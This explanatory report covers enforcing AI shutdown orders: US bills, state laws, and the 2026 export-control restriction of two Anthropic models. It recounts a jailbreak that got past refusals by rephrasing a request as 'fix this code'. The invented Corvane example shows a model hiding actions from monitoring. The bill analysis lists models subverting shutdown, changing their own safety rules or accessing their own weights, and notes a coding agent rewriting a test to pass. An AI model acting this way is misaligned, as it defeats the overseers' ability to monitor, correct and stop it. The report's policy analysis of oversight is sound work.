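# Enforcing emergency shutdown orders against AI companies: penalties, lawsuits and incident reporting

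## What would a mandatory AI shutdown law require, and do any exist?

A mandatory AI shutdown law requires companies running the most capable AI models to be able to slow or stop them, and to do so when an official orders it. Journalists and politicians usually call this a "kill switch". As of December 2026, the United States has no such law, federal or state. When the US Commerce Department wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Two bills in Congress would create a federal shutdown law, and California's governor has published recommendations for a state version. The European Union comes closer to having one, since its AI Act lets the European Commission press a company to withdraw a model from the market.

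Even if a law lets an official order a shutdown, its effect depends heavily on how it makes companies comply. A company may earn so much from a model that it would rather pay a fine than switch it off, and officials may learn that a model is dangerous only after it has caused damage.

### How a company runs a model, and how it stops one

These laws target frontier models, the most capable ones, which lawmakers usually identify by the computing power or money used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, but only if the company running them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

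Training adjusts a set of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a very large file that does nothing until someone loads it onto chips and runs it. Running the weights to get answers or actions is called inference.

Most people use a frontier model through a hosted service. The company keeps the model's weights on servers it owns or rents in data centers, and runs many copies at once. Requests come from people typing into an app or from customers' software through a programming interface. The company's systems check the account and pass the request to a server with room for it, which computes the answer piece by piece and sends it back. If the model works as an agent, other software acts on its output, for example by running a command or sending an email, and feeds the result back to the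 model. This loop can repeat for hours with nobody watching.

A company can throttle a model, suspend it or shut it down fully. Throttling means slowing the model, or limiting its users or computing power, without turning it off. Suspending usually means temporarily cutting off access for one account or for everyone. A full shutdown ends inference on every copy. The AI Kill Switch Act also mentions gentler options, such as disabling a single capability or moving customers back to an earlier version of the model. That last option matters if a hospital or a power company depends on the service, and the bill requires officials to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

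The bill lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate abilities but defines neither, so the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would write the detailed rules, would decide how they differ. Frazier (2026) criticizes kill-switch proposals more broadly in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, arguing that it remains unclear who decides, what gets shut off, and when that is justified.

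When a company shuts down a model, the weights stay in storage. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that receives an order to preserve them, along with its records of how the system behaved, so that investigators can examine them. The company can restart the model once the order ends. A shutdown affects only the copies the company controls. If the company has published the weights or someone has stolen them, anyone with a copy can keep running the model. A shutdown also does not undo what an agent has already done on someone else's computers.

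### Three duties that can fail separately

A shutdown order is an official command to throttle, suspend or switch off a model. The proposals combine three duties related to such orders, which are easy to confuse because the phrase "kill switch" covers all three.

The capability duty requires a company to be technically able to throttle, suspend and shut down a model at all times, even if no one ever orders it to. The obedience duty requires the company to carry out a shutdown order once an official gives one. The reporting duty requires it to tell an authority about listed kinds of incident within a set time. The AI Kill Switch Act calls such an event a "covered incident", which also allows officials to order a shutdown. SB 53 (California's main AI safety law) and the FRONTIER Act use the term "critical safety incident", which in the FRONTIER Act includes theft of the model's weights and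 loss of control of the model.

A company can break one of these duties while meeting the others. For example, an invented company, Corvane, hosts a frontier model that books freight for shipping firms. In January an inspector asks its engineers to stop every copy as a drill, and the command fails to reach a group of servers that Corvane rents abroad. Corvane has broken the capability duty, although it has no incident to report and no order to obey. The engineers repair the fault. In March the model begins hiding some of its bookings from the company's monitoring software. An engineer shuts it down within the hour, and the managers decide to tell nobody. Corvane has broken only the reporting duty, because the control worked and no official had ordered a shutdown. In June the model hides bookings again. This time Corvane reports the incident the same day, and the government orders a suspension.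 Corvane is able to stop the model but breaks the obedience duty by leaving it running, because its largest customers have ships at sea.

Officials would find out about these failures in different ways. A drill can expose a missing control before anyone is harmed. Open defiance of an order to take a public service offline is quick to detect, since anyone can send the model a request and see whether it answers. The March incident is harder to detect because the only people who know about it have a reason to keep quiet, and unless an employee speaks up, officials will never have grounds for an order. If an order had arrived in January, the fault that month would have kept Corvane from fully obeying it, and no fine would have stopped the copies abroad that day.

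Few of the texts contain all three duties, but the AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations do. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes emergency orders and incident reports but no standing duty to keep a shutdown control working, which looks like a gap. The state laws enacted so far require reports, published safety plans and, in Illinois, outside audits, but they don't give any official the power to stop a model.

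### Daily fines, lawsuits and reporting deadlines

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security impose a civil fine for each day a violation continues, making delay steadily more expensive. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing. The maximum daily penalty for defying an order is ten times the maximum for other violations. A company would owe nothing if it corrected a violation within a 30-day cure period, but this applies only to trivial violations and technical defects. How much that excuses would depend on what counts as a "technical defect", because a company might describe a stop command that fails to reach some servers as one.

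An attorney general, the chief legal officer of the United States or of a state, can sue for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and must answer to the judge as well as the regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security refer a case to the US Attorney General. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an emergency order, or is about to, the court must order compliance without the usual proof that the harm would be irreparable. A company can also go to court and ask for a stay, which suspends an order during a challenge. Under both bills, the company's first request for review does not suspend the order by itself.

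Fines and lawsuits overlap. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General has to sue for the daily penalty for defying an order; no regulator imposes it. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill also threatens executives personally, by making willful defiance a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Reporting deadlines belong with penalties and lawsuits, though they punish nobody directly, because officials cannot act on incidents they do not know about. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security may give an order only after it determines that a covered incident has occurred, and the company will often be the first to know, and sometimes the only one. Existing and proposed deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days, and the AI Kill Switch Act's is among the longest, which is odd for a bill about emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would give officials another source of information by requiring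 the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that tests and audits AI developers. If that organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to report this to the Secretary of Commerce.

### What is law and what is only a proposal

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it allow a shutdown order? | Who enforces it? |
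|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Federal bill, not passed | Yes, from the Secretary of Homeland Security | Homeland Security; US Attorney General on referral |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, not passed | No, it concerns reporting | Reports go to the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill, not passed | Yes, from the Secretary of Commerce | US Attorney General; state attorneys general can opt in to enforce the reporting and audit duties |
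| California SB 53 | Law in force since January 2026 | No | California attorney general |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Recommendations, not law | They propose one | Depends on the bill that follows |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, with the governor's signature since late 2025 | No | New York attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Illinois attorney general only |
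| EU AI Act | Law in force since August 2024 | In part: the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for failing to comply | European Commission, for general-purpose models |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Moran's own AI Incident Reporting Act would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases on to Congress, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill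 switch* (2026). All three bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the committees would have to start over.

States have enacted more laws, though milder ones. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, relies on published safety plans and incident reports and leaves its civil penalty to the state attorney general. Illinois followed in July 2026. It is the third state with such obligations, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

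California may be the first state to go beyond this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. The recommendations that followed would have companies develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not currently binding, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7. In *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), Lost Coast Outpost quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to put "real shutdown authority into law".

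Congress could also block some of this state activity through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary of the bill names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets but does not list shutdown orders among the barred subjects. The bill might therefore leave a California shutdown power in place while overriding the state reporting rules that supply information for using it.

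National politics has so far produced more bills than laws. Alarm grew after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Frazier cites a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. In August, Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that Congress had to act before the end of the year. In September, however, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants them to take up the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which both have Republican support.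 But President Donald Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring and says that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist shutdown. His objection does not address what to do about a company that could switch off a dangerous model but chooses not to.

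## What happened when the US government forced two models offline in June 2026?

The US government has forced a company to take frontier models offline once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide that night. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

### From release to return

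Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block what looks like help with a cyberattack. Before launch, US and British government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

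Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whose account appears in an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. When Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced the exploit. Although Anthropic ran these tests itself, they are good evidence that the paper's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what else Fable 5 might have done in response to the same trick.

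The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any other country, or to a foreign national anywhere, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could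 not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. Both models were off by midnight, according to R Street, a think tank critical of the order. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards, which makes sense if officials worried mostly about who could use the models. Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the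 government earlier access to major new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

### How an export law worked as an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. BIS can instead send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

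Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits well. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, ties those controls to technologies the government has identified through public notice and comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. The second ground covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order applied equally to people in countries such as Canada.

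It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The government's theory was that letting a foreigner use a hosted model amounts to exporting it, even though the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts as an export both sending an item out of the country and "releasing" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreigner's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

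Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call access to Fable 5 a release, because users see none of the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, yet BIS's definition of a deemed export excludes object code. The comparison helps Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter, because BIS wrote an explicit exception for object code but none for a model's answers.

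BIS's past practice also counts against the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry still relies on, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although they sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

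Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. The user plainly receives the answer, which avoids the argument over release. But this theory would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch those answers, which the two sides disputed.

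No court ruled on the shutdown. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on June 23, according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access. It requires licenses for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies, but not for using a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule deleted the export classification for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

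### Why Anthropic complied within hours

The penalties made it very risky for Anthropic to leave the models on and fight in court, even with a legal case this good. The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, which would have been easier once Anthropic had the letter.

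Nobody knows how BIS would have counted violations by a chat service. If each foreign user had counted as one violation, 10,000 users would have exposed Anthropic to fines of about $3.7 billion, and a million users to about $374 billion. Investors had recently valued the company at just over $900 billion. A judge might well have rejected the larger figure, but Anthropic could have tested that only by defying the order.

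BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from all transactions under the export rules and bars other businesses from taking part in such transactions with it. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a prior hearing for up to 180 days, and can renew it. Such an order could have blocked shipments of advanced chips to data centers abroad for Anthropic, which might have hurt the company more than losing two models for a few weeks.

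Fear of losing government contracts probably doesn't explain much of Anthropic's obedience, because the government had less federal business left to withhold. In February, President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labeled the company a supply chain risk. A divided appeals court later sided with the Pentagon, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

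Anthropic also had its own reasons to comply. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and a criminal case would have alarmed investors. It called the order a misunderstanding and seems to have expected a short outage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

### What a purpose-built law would have added

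Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing, so the administration had just declined to create the kind of power it then needed. On June 18, four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions about the decision that also make a decent checklist for a shutdown law. The members included Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced competing shutdown bills five weeks later.

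The members asked several questions about the trigger, including whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why this matters. A government can restrict only models that let attackers do something they could not do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's tests on other models are a strong defense under the first approach but irrelevant under the second. Lutnick's letter did not tell the company which approach applied. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a covered incident before the government could act.

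Written reasons would have helped with security as well as fairness, because a company can't fix a fault quickly if it has to work out which fault officials mean. Anthropic received only verbal evidence, and its first public statement referred to a report that the company believed was the basis of the order.

Commerce could also have started with a narrower measure, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later when it approved a list of trusted users. For Fable 5, it might have asked Anthropic to block all security-related coding until a fix was ready, since the company's systems can already pass blocked requests to an older model. But officials would have had to trust the filters, and a hole in those filters had alarmed them in the first place. Restricting only foreigners shut out everyone, because sign-up forms do not ask for nationality and, as R Street points out, an American could forward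 the answers to someone abroad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the model gone for Americans as well.

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. It could apply for a license, but only from the department that had just restricted it. An emergency law can delay review until after an order takes effect, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

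The order had no end date, which left Anthropic unsure what it had to do. One official told Axios, according to Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable 5. Lutnick later said instead that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). If the order had expired after, say, ten days unless renewed in writing, officials would have had to settle on a condition.

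### Was the speed worth the cost?

The case for moving fast is stronger than most critics acknowledge. Three days after the public release of a very capable hacking model, the government learned of a hole in its safeguards. Writing a regulation would have taken months. If officials overreacted, customers would lose a service for a few weeks, but if they waited and the danger was real, they could not take back what attackers had already learned. Hoefer makes a similar argument about capabilities that have already spread. Krikorian calls the shutdown reckless in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, but accepts that the capability is real and that a control can buy time. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report rests on a single source and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

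A delay helps only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic and R Street both said attackers could get it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Officials may have feared that the trick would eventually unlock abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. They never said so publicly, and their long feud with Anthropic made it easy to suspect other motives.

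Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 signed a letter against the shutdown, and Moussouris concluded that the shutdown harmed US cybersecurity because defenders use models every day to find and fix bugs. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says its Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. But he also cites figures showing that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in open-source projects and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. With a backlog that size, a pause of under three weeks in finding more bugs probably did little harm. Losing help with writing patches may have mattered more, though nobody seems to have measured it.

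Foreign customers lost access without warning because of a dispute in Washington. R Street and CEPA both expect other governments to respond by relying less on American AI, which seems plausible. A better shutdown law would fix only part of the problem, because a hospital in Lyon would still depend on an American official's decision, even if the official had to give reasons.

### What the case shows about obedience

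Anthropic took two popular models offline worldwide in under seven hours, on a Friday evening. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but a hosted model does have one, because it runs on the company's servers. In terms of the capability duty, Anthropic could shut its models down for everyone but could not block only foreigners.

There are also hints that a binding order changes behavior. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order, although the company disputes that account. On June 26, another developer, which CEPA identifies as OpenAI, limited the release of new models to trusted partners because the government asked it to. It may have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

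The case provides much less evidence about which penalty worked. The threat of fines, prison and denial of export privileges, along with the planned stock offering, gave Anthropic several reasons to comply. It never resisted, so the government never had to collect a fine or persuade a judge. The case also doesn't test a reporting duty, since the warning came from Amazon's research. The order was also fairly easy to obey, because Anthropic could keep selling its other models and hope to have these two back soon. A company told to switch off its main product indefinitely, while its competitors kept theirs running, would have much more to gain by refusing.

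## When could an order be given under the AI Kill Switch Act, and what must the company then do?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or switch off a model after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company would then have to save the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill, which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is only 15 widely spaced pages long and leaves open several questions that a company's lawyers would raise.

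The bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it lapses in January, the sponsors can fix the wording before reintroducing it, and Lieu will have joined the House Democratic leadership by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers models above its $100 million computing threshold, measured at prevailing US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a model, or a system that incorporates one, and offer the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The $500 million revenue test counts a company's gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Companies that run or offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

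Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explains in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill is broader than the state laws because it includes systems built on top of a model. A firm that builds a successful agent on someone else's model could have to maintain its own off switch. But Bhargava expects the revenue threshold to exempt ordinary businesses that only add a chatbot to their software.

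The amount of computing needed to reach the $100 million threshold would depend on cloud prices, and the bill doesn't specify whether the Secretary should use prices from the time of training or current ones. If a model took $120 million worth of computing to train and prices then fell by 30%, the same computing would cost $84 million. If the Secretary used current prices, the model would no longer be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

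A bigger problem is that the revenue condition counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous year, and a new model has none. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days when the Commerce Department restricted them. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of those two until 2027 at the earliest. Models would then be exempt when officials know least about them. The bill could instead be read to cover a company once any of its frontier models earns enough, and to apply the duties to all of them. The bill's requirement that a company be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" supports this reading, because it implies that a company could have several. The sponsors probably intended this, but they should have made it explicit in the bill.

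The Secretary could fix some of these problems, since the bill requires a rule updating the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work relevant to national security, and how companies deploy their models and share the weights. The bill itself defines a covered incident, and the updating power doesn't extend to that definition, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which incidents count.

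### What counts as a covered incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
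- A loss-of-control scenario occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: the model disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gets unauthorized access to its own weights. Such behavior does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

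Only the clause on deaths and damage has a minimum severity. If a freight-booking model hid some of its bookings from the company's monitoring software, as in the invented Corvane example, that alone would be a covered incident under the bill, even if nobody lost money. This is sensible, because a model that evades monitoring might later do something more harmful, and officials shouldn't have to wait for ten deaths before they can act.

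The definition of loss of control is much broader, though. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and instead rewrites the test that detects it. Its developer did not intend that goal, so on a literal reading the company has lost control of the model. AI agents routinely take shortcuts like this. Every large developer might therefore have a covered incident to report most days, and the Secretary would almost always have grounds for some kind of order. The main limit would be that the order must be proportionate.

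In other respects the list is narrow. It leaves out the theft of a model's weights by people, which the FRONTIER Act includes. It also has no clause about weak safeguards, even though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Anthropic episode and to any deployed model that "has insufficient guardrails". In June the government knew of a trick that Amazon's researchers had found while testing Fable 5. Nobody had died, and the model had not hidden anything. A government lawyer could argue that a model answering a forbidden request pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control. Even then, the research would probably count as structured testing, so the bill would most likely not have authorized the shutdown that its sponsors cite as a reason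 for passing it.

### From the Secretary's finding to the company's confirmation

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", but the bill sets no standard of proof and does not require officials to hear the company beforehand or give it written reasons. Congress would get a report on the finding, the company and each measure ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for sending it.

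The Secretary would then choose a measure "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order could require the company to stop inference, cut off users, shut the model down, or suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern". "Use pattern" could be the most useful phrase in the bill. If the government had held this power in June and had valid grounds for an order, it could have tried blocking security-related coding on Fable 5 while leaving everything else running.

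Once the order arrives, the company must do three things "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records a system automatically collects about its own operation. It must, as far as practicable, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. It must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection.

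Preserving the weights matters because engineers rushing to fix a fault may replace the version that caused the problem, leaving investigators with nothing to examine. Notifying users matters most to customers who need a fallback, such as a hospital that uses the model to sort test results. But the bill sets no minimum warning time, so the notice might arrive after the service has stopped. Bhargava says some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts. A customer could negotiate a backup at the same time.

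The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had the same fault, since it applied "until further notice". A company under an order would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to end it, and might not know what fix would be enough.

### Throttling, fallback and the idea of deployment corrections

The bill's sponsors describe a graduated response, in which the government starts with a mild measure if the danger is mild. The text lists throttling, disabling or restricting a capability, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. To disable a capability, a company might stop an agent from running commands while still letting it answer questions.

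The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term seems to come from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report adapts incident response, in which a security team prepares for an attack, watches for it, contains it and then recovers. Its version for AI companies has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

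A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), explains why companies need such a plan. Tests before release can't find every risk, and new uses or connections to other software can create risks later. To correct a problem, a company can restrict certain users, limit how often people can use the model, ban certain features or uses, or, at the extreme, shut the model down completely. It can combine these corrections, but it has to set thresholds in advance for when to use each one. It also has to keep logging and monitoring the model so that it notices when a threshold has been crossed.

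O'Brien and colleagues, writing about what companies should do for themselves, listed possible harm to the company among the disincentives. That is a decent argument for letting an official give the order, as the bill does. However, the bill calls for measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk without setting thresholds for which incidents justify throttling and which justify a shutdown.

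The graduated list appears among the things the Secretary must "consider" when writing the rule on shutdown capability, so the final rule could omit it. The clause on emergency orders instead refers to the shorter list of stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting down. Since an order "may include" those measures, the Secretary could probably order throttling too, but the company might have no way to do it if the rule never required that capability. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the emergency power as following the graduated framework, as the sponsors do, but the bill's text doesn't guarantee that it will.

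### Wording that could delay an order

An order can be given only after an incident has occurred, whereas the graduated framework would apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the order clause doesn't go that far. The gap is smaller in practice because the Secretary could act on concealment or loss of control, which usually come before serious damage. It remains for dangers officials learn about before the model does anything wrong, such as a newly discovered ability to design a pathogen. The 2024 paper recommends corrections for "potential or observed" dangerous behavior, and the sponsors could copy that wording into the order clause.

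The phrase "as soon as practicable" could also let a company delay, because the company knows far more than the Secretary about what is practicable. It could keep a model running for another week and say that engineering problems prevented an earlier shutdown. Anthropic took two models offline in under seven hours, which suggests that a company can stop a hosted model within a day. Some flexibility makes sense, since a fixed limit might be too short for a company that first has to move a power grid operator to a backup. Nothing in the bill prevents the Secretary from writing a deadline into the order, but it would be safer for the bill to require one.

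Oddly, the bill never explicitly requires the company to obey an order. It lets the Secretary give one, and then requires the company to preserve records, notify users and confirm that it has carried the order out. A company that leaves the model running can't honestly confirm this, so refusing would break the duty to confirm. The duty to obey, the most important in the bill, is therefore only implied. A company might also confirm a shutdown on Monday, restart the model on Thursday and argue that it had done everything the text required.

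A judge would probably reject that argument. The power to give an order makes little sense without a duty to follow it, and the bill directs officials to "verify compliance with the order". The fine for violating this part of the bill is also ten times the ordinary maximum, which suggests it is meant to punish more than a missing confirmation. Still, a company that wanted more time could take the question to court. Homeland Security's interpretation might not settle it, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress could remove the problem by adding a sentence that requires the company to comply by the time stated in the order and to keep complying until the Secretary lifts it.

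### What happened at Hugging Face

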